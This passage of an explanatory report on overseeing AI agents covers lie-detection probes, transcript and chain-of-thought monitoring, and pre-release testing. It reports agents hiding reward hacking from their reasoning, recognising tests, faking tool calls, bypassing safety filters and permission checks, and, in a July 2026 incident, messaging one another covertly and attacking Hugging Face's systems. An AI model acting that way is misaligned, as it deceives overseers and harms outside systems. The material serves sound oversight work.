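Reliable labels are scarce because nobody has a large collection of confirmed lies by a capable, misaligned model. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead used falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript. Their probes kept improving as they added data, up to about 153,000 training examples, though most of that data is artificial. Evaluation mistakes can also make a method look better than it is. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a 2025 probe whose creators had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected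 the code that set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

Probes also fail on new kinds of input, as they did on long prompts. Training on long prompts fixes that failure, but it raised Kramár and colleagues' training cost 22-fold. They got similar results by training a better probe design only on short prompts. Other failures are harder to foresee. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that earlier probes struggled with role-play, where a model may state falsehoods in character. The retailer could test a probe on its own past refunds, including known mistakes, and repeat the test whenever the model or the task changes.

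Explanations may be incomplete, since a dictionary can lack a feature for the property that matters and a sentence cannot convey all the information in thousands of numbers. This is a strong reason not to treat a clean reading as proof of safety. Incompleteness matters less when investigators use a reading only to decide where to look. With the bias against AI regulation, for example, the features led the agent to question the model about policy, and the model's answers confirmed the bias.

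Most outsiders cannot use any of these methods, because reading activations requires either the model's weights, the numbers that define it, or the cooperation of whoever runs it. The retailer rents its model and has neither. It could switch to a model with public weights and run its own probes with the kind of software Khatri describes, which can read, for example, only the last token of a prompt or every token of a reply. It could also ask the developer to run probes and share the scores, but it would have to trust the developer's account. *AuditBench* suggests that outsiders looking for hidden behaviour lose less than one might expect, since varied prompting worked best in its tests. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" is a promising way for outsiders to tell a lie from an error, because a provider could supply those probabilities without releasing its weights.

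Finally, training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. If a developer penalises the model whenever the probe raises an alarm, the model may learn to stop lying, or it may learn to lie in a way that the probe misses, and the alarms stop either way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2025 experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which probes that judged single tokens became highly vulnerable, while those that combined tokens by taking the highest score or a learned weighting remained robust. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, but consider doing so an important next step. Until there is more evidence, the safest course is for developers to keep the probes they use for oversight out of training, and to keep at least one of them out of decisions about which version of a model to use.

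## Inspecting transcripts and written reasoning

The retailer can read the transcripts of its own runs, but not its rented model's activations. A reader may want to know whether a run went wrong, which step caused the failure, or why the model took that step, and each question needs different evidence. For the mistaken refund, the retailer can answer the first two questions from the return form and the tool calls, but these don't show whether the model overlooked customer 118 or noticed her and guessed.

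### Detecting that a run failed

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies silent failures, in which an agent misses its goal, reports no error and finishes with a fluent reply. These are harder to find than failures where a program crashes or a tool returns an error. The study uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The final state of the database determines whether the agent succeeded.

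Asking a language model, Mistral-24B, whether each run had succeeded did not work. It called 99% of the runs failures. That was often correct, because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, but the probabilities it gave ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance. The test used only one fairly small model and one prompt, but Naagarajan and Streif cite another study that tried five models with five prompts on a similar benchmark. No combination had an AUROC above 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5.

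The text doesn't reliably show whether a run succeeded, because successful and failed runs can end with the same polite handover to a human. Counting the steps scored 0.716 at telling them apart, mainly because agents on the airline tasks worked longer before giving up. The best single method scored 0.787 by measuring how far the model's activations were from those in successful runs.

Even that method would produce mostly false alarms. At a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alerts would be correct if 5% of runs fail, and only 6% would be correct if 1% of runs fail. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should read first.

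The retailer should check the outcome directly where it can, such as by comparing the payee with the return form, instead of reviewing transcripts. Transcript review is more useful for problems that nobody has thought to write a check for.

### Reviewing transcripts at scale

AI companies run far more agents than their staff can follow. The UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing the other agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. The monitoring model receives a transcript and a description of the behaviour to look for. It returns a judgment, often with a short summary, and the software sends suspicious runs to a person, who decides what to do.

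*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, links to OpenAI's account of one of its agents contacting an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Detection was much faster than the response, so a company that wants to limit damage may gain more from giving reviewers a quick way to pause a run than from a faster monitor. A single success also doesn't show how many similar runs the monitor missed, or how many harmless ones reviewers had to read.

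Those are the two error rates that matter, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, combines them into one score:

score = share of bad runs flagged × share of harmless runs not flagged

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that catches 90% of bad runs and leaves 95% of harmless ones alone scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The score is useful for comparing models, but it ignores how rare bad runs are.

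Rein thinks current models are relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. But an agent writes much of its own transcript, so he argues that companies should treat transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as they would any critical security system. Rein and Kaufman, working as outside testers, report finding several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

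### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the step that caused a run to fail and, in a multi-agent system, the agent responsible, so that developers know what to repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced automated failure attribution as a research problem, along with a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best method for identifying the step was right in only 14.2%.

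*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which can come after the first mistake. If one agent invents a fact and another has the job of checking facts, the run is recoverable until the checker misses the error, so the checker's step is decisive. At the retailer, the run was still recoverable when the search returned two customers. The agent's call to refund customer 204 was the decisive step, unless somebody had the job of approving it.

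The logs in Who&When contain each agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that this made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the 184 failures. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that includes each agent's inputs, tool logs and configuration, and the software needed to rerun the system. They then varied how much of this information an automated investigator could use.

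| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace, plus re-running the system | 67% | 33% |

The paper calls the rise from 17% to 30% a 76% improvement, which is correct in relative terms. The rise is a good reason to record what an agent read as well as what it wrote.

Accuracy of 30% is well above the roughly 4% expected from random guessing. That estimate is based on *ReCast* (2026), which uses two of TraceElephant's three subsets and counts an average of 25 candidate steps per run. But the investigator still named the wrong step in more than two-thirds of runs, even though it was given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, its accuracy with the full trace was 26%. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

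People also disagree about the decisive step. Before discussing the uncertain cases, TraceElephant's annotators had agreement scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some runs have several candidate steps. In TRAIL, a benchmark that labels every error in a run, Naagarajan and Streif found that 81% of traces contained more than one error, with an average of four. *Strained Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models located TRAIL's errors with only about 11% accuracy.

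### The last-step shortcut

A method can score well on failure attribution without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step. In three groups of failures from their own τ-bench runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. The table compares the best such rule with a method that uses the run's content. For τ-bench, that method is based on the model's activations, and for Who&When, it is the one with the best published result.

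| Failed runs | Best rule that reads nothing | Method that uses the content |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline, smaller Llama model | 88% (last step) | 53% |
| τ-bench shop, smaller Llama model | 96% (last step) | 12% |
| τ-bench airline, larger Llama model | 67% (last step) | 31% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 12% (last step) | 28% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 16% (first step) | 52% |

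The last-step rule does so well on those τ-bench runs because of how the labels were assigned. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach. No step had made failure inevitable, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up, at or near the end of the run. Naagarajan and Streif checked after each step whether the correct actions could still produce the right database. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a decisive step, meaning one after which they could not. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

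A high score on such labels may therefore show only that a method has learned the convention. Mistral-24B tended to disagree with the labels when asked to name the decisive step, and it scored 41% on one group of airline runs. It scored 85% on the same runs when told that giving up counts as the decisive step, so most of its original error came from a different idea of what "decisive" meant. Someone repairing the agent might well have found an early cause more useful.

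Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that reads nothing

A method that scored 70% on the third group in the table would have a lift of only three points, while one that scored 52% on the automatically generated part of Who&When would have a lift of 36. Several published systems still have a clear advantage after this correction, but even the best of the original Who&When results fell below the last-step rule on one part of the benchmark.

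Rerunning an agent from different points in a failed run can locate the failure without a labelling convention. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applies this method to 47 failed coding runs, estimating the chance of success from each point and looking for the largest drop. The median drop came 28% of the way through the run, and no run was lost only at the last step. Seven runs showed no open sign of failure after the first edit.

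These results seem to conflict with Naagarajan and Streif's finding that only 7.6% of 198 coding failures had a step that made success impossible. This is probably because a coding agent can usually undo its edits, so success stays possible long after it has become unlikely. The drop in the chance of success is a more useful measure for repairs, but measuring it requires running the system many times from the same point. The retailer could do this in a test copy of its shop, but not with real customers and payments.

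### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the returns agent had written "two customers match, I'll assume the more recent one", the retailer would know that the agent had noticed the problem and guessed. If it had written "the payment warning will worry the employee, so I'll leave it out", that would be strong evidence of concealment.

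Investigators already use transcripts and written reasoning as evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. Knowing the agents' motives matters because different motives call for different changes to training and evaluation.

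According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, automated monitors can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour when they check a model's chain of thought than when they check only its actions and outputs.

Written reasoning is reliable evidence of a model's motives only if the model needs to write it to do the task and if it honestly shows what drives the model's actions. Otherwise, the model can make the important decision without writing it down, or mislead the reader by writing something other than its real reasons. Readable reasoning can still be dishonest. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer, but treats its faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning as a separate matter.

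### Does the model need to write?

A model is most likely to need written reasoning for long, hard problems. Choosing between two customers with the same surname is easy enough that a model could do it without writing anything, so the retailer would learn little from finding no mention of customer 118.

Models can now do much harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave models maths problems and did not let them write out any working. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take such a student up to about six minutes. These times measure how hard the problems were, not how fast the models solved them.

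A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider range of tasks to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The result was roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though with wide uncertainty because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

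OpenAI disclosed the problem when it released the model, in a model card that reported "a substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored, according to the technology news site The Stack. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes at several stages of development. It measured monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what it writes.

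| Stage | Effect found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, where a model learns to predict text | Better prediction improves reasoning without writing |
| Architecture, the model's basic design | Some changes improve reasoning without writing |
| Reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for good results | Can increase control over what the model writes |
| Training on text produced by other models | Can increase control over what the model writes |

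OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when allowed to. The company still expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. The pretraining result is the most troubling, because better prediction is one of the main ways developers improve a model, and they are unlikely to give it up. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all frontier developers to publish their figures.

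Experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) expected monitoring to weaken as models came to depend less on written reasoning. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### Does the writing show the real reasons?

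In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that frontier models had little control over their written reasoning. That was reassuring because a model that can't choose what to write can't easily leave out its motives. In the UK institute's less reassuring December tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to omit the content, so the tests don't measure how often models omit things without being told to.

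Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less accurate record of how it reaches decisions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this could happen if developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks. It could also happen, to a lesser degree, if they reward only the final answer, because many of the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer.

Google has since measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the effect on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. When training put pressure on the reasoning, the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often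 as before, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change.

Over the same training run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. A monitor that searched the reasoning for those words would have shown a large drop in hacking while hacking was increasing.

Developers can apply this pressure by mistake. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training. It investigated and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly persuasive and estimated that it removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

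An extra stage of training may reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes one that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. No monitor is involved, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But text can predict an action without explaining it. For example, "I will now refund customer 204" tells a reader what the returns agent will do next, but not why it chose that customer.

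### What a deployer can read

The retailer may never see its agent's full reasoning. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of what AI providers offer, found that OpenAI gives its customers only summaries, while some of Anthropic's models leave the reasoning out by default. The retailer would then depend on the provider to monitor the full reasoning, and would need some way to judge how well the provider does so.

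*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes treating monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. The earliest condition to fail shows where monitoring first broke down. One condition is that the monitor recognises harm, because even honest and complete reasoning is of no use if the monitor misses the harm it reveals.

When the retailer has reasoning to read, it should give more weight to an admission than to the absence of one. A line about hiding the payment warning would justify taking the agent out of service while the developer investigates, perhaps with the internal methods that the retailer cannot use. If the reasoning doesn't mention the warning, the model may have missed it, or it may have decided to leave it out without writing that down.

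## Testing before release

The retailer can use transcripts and written reasoning to review returns that its agent has already handled. Before the agent deals with real customers, the retailer can also give it a few thousand practice returns and count the mistakes. This test shows how one version of the agent behaved on the chosen inputs under the stated conditions. The version includes the model, its instructions, its tools and any safeguards, and changing any of them can change the result.

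Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much such details matter. In tests where automated attackers planted instructions in coding tasks to hijack the system, one attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and a stronger one in 56.87%. A filter diverts requests that look like cybersecurity work to an older model, which gave 95% of the replies in the weaker attacker's test. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% therefore measures the product that customers use, including the filter and the older model, and gives little information about Fable 5.1.

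Tests also differ in what they measure. A capability test measures what a system can do at its best, so testers often remove safeguards and allow plenty of time. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether a model can break into a program through a particular flaw. A tendency test measures what a system does when it has a choice. In Anthropic's automated audit, one AI model simulates the users and often the tools in about 2,100 scenarios, and another scores the behaviour of the model under test. Most of the scenarios are handwritten edge cases, so Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare models, not to predict how often a behaviour will occur in use.

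Other tests check whether oversight mechanisms, such as a monitor, approval point or stop button, work when an agent misbehaves. Anthropic repeated its hijacking tests with probes checking the tool results, and the two attackers' success rates fell to 2.05% and 12.80%. The retailer needs this kind of test even if its agent behaves perfectly in practice, because a well-behaved agent never gives anyone a reason to use the stop button.

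### What 3,000 runs without a failure can show

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 independent practice runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 1 in 1,000

When a large test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives a good approximation of the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were above that limit, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

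If each run is one action and the deployed agents take a million actions a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 1,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the retailer would need three million runs without a failure.

The calculation assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) allowed for missed failures when they searched about 700,000 samples of a model's real use for new kinds of misbehaviour. If the search caught every failure, the bound would be three divided by 700,000, or about 1 in 230,000. But they assumed that the search would reliably find a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up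 to ten new kinds, so they could rule out only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000.

The runs must also resemble real use. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 practice returns involved two customers with the same surname. Even with no failures in those 30 runs, the failure rate on such returns could still be as high as 9.5%. If the retailer expands into a country with less varied surnames, and these cases rise from 1% to 10% of its returns, they alone could cause up to 9,500 failures per million returns. The test puts no upper limit on the failure rate for kinds of return it left out.

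### Inputs and tools change

Williams and colleagues tried to make tests resemble real use by replaying past conversations. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used an AI grader to count misbehaviour in these replies. After the newer model's release, they used the same grader on its real conversations to see how accurately the test had forecast its misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

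The replays were good at predicting large changes. In 13 cases where a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with seven times for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Over the few months between releases, accurately reproducing the tools and surrounding software therefore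 mattered more than using the latest conversations.

A test can go out of date even if nobody replaces the model. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. The retailer should repeat its tests when it changes the agent's customer search, just as it would for a new model.

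### Models can recognise tests

Even a realistic set of returns is a poor guide if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when someone was testing it. Williams and colleagues measured several signs of recognition in GPT-5.2:

| Sign of recognition | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
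| The model's written reasoning states that it is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The first row shows that the model can recognise tests, but not that it usually thinks about them. The copy read the whole transcript and mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The other rows are more worrying because they show what the model considered without being asked.

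A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Among later models, Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, according to Anthropic, while Mythos 5.1 did so about as often as earlier models.

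Replaying real conversations largely removes the clues. In the replays, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased model must not act on live systems during testing. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. An AI judge asked to pick the real run from each pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

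*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes other ways to make tests realistic. LURE adds a test request to the end of a real agent session, and DISH runs the model inside the actual agent software instead of an imitation. Artificial tests can exaggerate a problem as well as hide one. In tests of Google's Gemini agents that the paper cites, measured sabotage fell to near zero when the surroundings were more realistic and there were fewer nudges to misbehave.

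A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a strange request makes a model suspicious during a test, the same request would probably do so in real use, so the result still applies. Clues such as an obviously fake mail server are a bigger problem because they are absent in real use.

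### The July 2026 evaluation

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but deployed copies of an agent may share accounts, files and services. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has limited coverage of scenarios with several agents. The model running the audit plays the other agents, so the audit may not reproduce how real agents interact.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show what such tests can miss. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each meant to work alone. According to METR, some agents, most of which had been given impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, which reached parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

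The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed with answers they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

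Testing the agents separately would not have revealed this behaviour. METR found that together they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The 700 agents' failures were also not independent, because most joined after others had shown that the attack worked. The bound of 1 in 1,000 does not hold for agents that can influence one another in this way.

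The incident also shows that a test is itself a deployment, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the finished product. OpenAI had turned off its usual cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capabilities. That is reasonable, but it makes isolation, monitoring and a reliable way to stop the test more important.

OpenAI had chances to intervene earlier. According to its technical report, staff traced a security alert on 27 June to an ExploitGym test, but the response team advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests and rebuilt the shared service, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were communicating again by the next day. Rebuilding the service had not removed the impossible tasks or the agents' tendency to look for ways around them. Hugging Face cut off the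 agents' access on 13 July, six days before an alert led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

Even the test's records were not fully reliable. METR found that agents had faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler faking. METR's investigation was also limited. It focused on 7 to 13 July, did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and relied on AI agents to analyse most of the material.

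OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but detecting this incident again is easier than detecting a new kind, because OpenAI now knows what to look for. Its new rules for responding to alerts may matter as much as the monitoring. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

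In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), the computer scientist Daniel Alabi recommends reassessing a long-running test whenever the agent gains new capabilities. Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that it was investigating three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, according to *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*.

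### Staged release and shadow operation

A staged release gives a new version to a few users first and expands only if the results are acceptable. If the retailer sends 1% of its million daily actions to a new agent that fails on average once in every 1,000 actions, it can expect about ten failures a day instead of 1,000, but it still has to notice them. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update, for example, was already in general use when users' complaints exposed the problem.

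Anthropic monitored internal use of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 before release. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, the models worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks disabled. Monitoring early use can catch behaviour that smaller tests would often miss. A test of 3,000 runs has a 74% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. But early users may not be typical, since Anthropic's employees probably use a model differently from a retailer's customer-service staff.

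In shadow operation, a new version receives real inputs, but its actions have no effect. The retailer could give a new returns agent each day's return forms, record the refunds it requests without paying them, and compare the payees with those staff had confirmed. This would reveal a refund to the wrong customer without the retailer losing 134 euros. The comparison becomes less reliable after the first blocked action, because the agent's next step may depend on a response that the software has to simulate.

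### Planted errors and restore drills

The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues suggest for checking reviewers can also show how many real errors those reviewers miss. Suppose the retailer adds 40 faulty refund requests to a month's work, and reviewers catch 30, or 75%. In the same month, they find 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, then:

estimated real errors = 12 / 0.75 = 16

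The reviewers have therefore probably missed about four errors. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 60% to 86%, which implies two to eight missed errors. The choice of planted errors matters even more. If they were obvious and reviewers catch only 30% of real errors, the estimated total becomes 12 / 0.3 = 40 real errors, of which the reviewers missed 28.

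Reviewers may also recognise planted requests, just as models recognise tests. The retailer should base the planted requests on past mistakes, mix them into ordinary work and vary them. It must also stop the software from paying a planted refund, even if a reviewer approves it. The same method can test automated monitors. OpenAI is adding automated checks that regularly test whether its security controls work.

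A restore drill tests backups, just as planted errors test reviewers. The retailer could restore last night's backup to a separate system, check that it contains the latest orders, and measure how long it takes before staff can process a return. A single drill would reveal a backup whose newest order is three months old. The retailer should also practise stopping its agents and check that queued refunds stop too.

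### Turning incidents into tests

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test of how often models attack systems outside their assigned task. In early experiments, using the instructions and agent software from OpenAI's coding product reduced these attacks by more than 99%. Anthropic now also measures whether models try to escape a test environment, and part of its audit has models continue real sessions in which a model acted recklessly.

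Such tests are good at catching a known fault if it recurs, but they can make developers focus too narrowly on past incidents. Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly for this reason, and because a transcript from one model may not be typical of another. The retailer should therefore test more than the return that went to customer 204. It could add customers who share an address, a customer with two accounts, and a return form that names someone other than the buyer.

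## Built-in mechanisms and later inspection compared

Testing before release will miss some faults, so the retailer also needs ways to deal with a returns agent that goes wrong in use. It can spend on mechanisms around the agent, such as approval points and independent logs, or on inspecting what the agent did and why. Most deployers will do some of both, but there are serious arguments for prioritizing either one.

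### The case for building oversight in

The argument for built-in mechanisms runs as follows:

1. They work without any understanding of the model, which nobody yet has in enough depth.
2. They hold whatever the model intends, because software outside the model enforces them.
3. They can act before an action does harm.
4. An overseer who cannot reliably understand the model should therefore rely on them first.

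An approval point can hold an email without any knowledge of the model, but someone still has to judge whether the email should go out. Sometimes a simple rule is enough, such as checking that the recipient owns the attached order history. Refund amounts can be much harder to check. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a simulated online shop where an agent works out what a customer is owed for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy instead of an outdated one, read a memo that shifts the promised dates because of a strike, leave out promotional orders, subtract earlier refunds, apply an annual cap and ignore a false claim in the customer's message. Software that checks the amount would have to do most of the same work.

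These mechanisms work whatever the model intends, but only on actions that pass through them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. People can isolate a model without understanding how it works, but they have to set up the isolation correctly.

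A gap also matters more when an agent is trying to get around a restriction, because it may search for an unguarded route that an agent making an honest mistake would take only by chance. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for instance, used a token from a file unrelated to its task.

Acting early has a cost too, because less is known at that point. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, H the harm if it goes ahead, and c the cost of holding a correct action for review. If review always stops a wrong action, holding is worthwhile when

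p × H > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (H + c)

Suppose that holding a correct action costs the retailer one euro. If it can reverse a mistaken refund for 20 euros, it should hold refunds that are more than 4.8% likely to be wrong. If it can't reverse the refund and would lose the full 134 euros, the threshold falls to 0.7%. For an action that could leak a customer's order history, which the retailer might count as a loss of 1,000 euros, the threshold is 0.1%. Weak evidence therefore justifies holding an irreversible action but not a cheap, reversible one. The calculation overstates the benefit of holding actions, however, because it assumes that reviewers reject every bad action, and people often approve them.

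The case for built-in mechanisms is strongest when a fact outside the model determines whether an action is wrong, every route to the action passes through the same check, and nobody can undo the harm. The misdirected email meets the first and third conditions. The retailer could meet the second by making its mail server the only way for the agent to send out customer data.

### The case for inspection

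Inspection can help show why a system acted as it did, which matters because the same action can have different causes that need different repairs. If the returns agent overlooked the warning about mismatched names, the retailer could make the warning more prominent, but that would not help if the agent hid it. An approval point could stop the bad refund in either case, but it would not show which repair to make. Inspection can also reveal a fault that has not yet led to any action and so would not appear in a log of actions. For example, auditors found the hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model.

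Tests before release, as well as inspection, can expose a fault before it does harm, and some causes of failure lie outside the model. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of failed runs in the Who&When benchmark. In 26 of the 58 runs by hand-built systems, the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark's human annotators blamed one of the other agents for 21 of those 25 failures. A text search for the error message found the cause, which no probe on the model could have found.

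Inspection has no close substitute when the aim is to learn an AI system's motives, but it is unreliable. Probes raise false alarms, and UK AISI reported that agents are becoming harder to monitor. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) sets out claims that an outside evaluator should test before anyone relies on a developer's monitors. These include claims that the monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and that they are themselves trustworthy. The monitors may not be trustworthy because developers often build them from their own internal models, which may share the faults of the agents they watch.

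Unreliable inspection can still be useful if people use it only to choose which runs to read. Relying on it alone to decide whether an agent can act freely is much riskier.

Inspection may also come too late. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, and the company found it in August. Reading a transcript seven months later can prevent a repeat, but it doesn't help the organisation whose system the model entered. Delay is less of a problem with a monitor that reads the transcript during the run and can pause the agent.

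### Inspection depends on records

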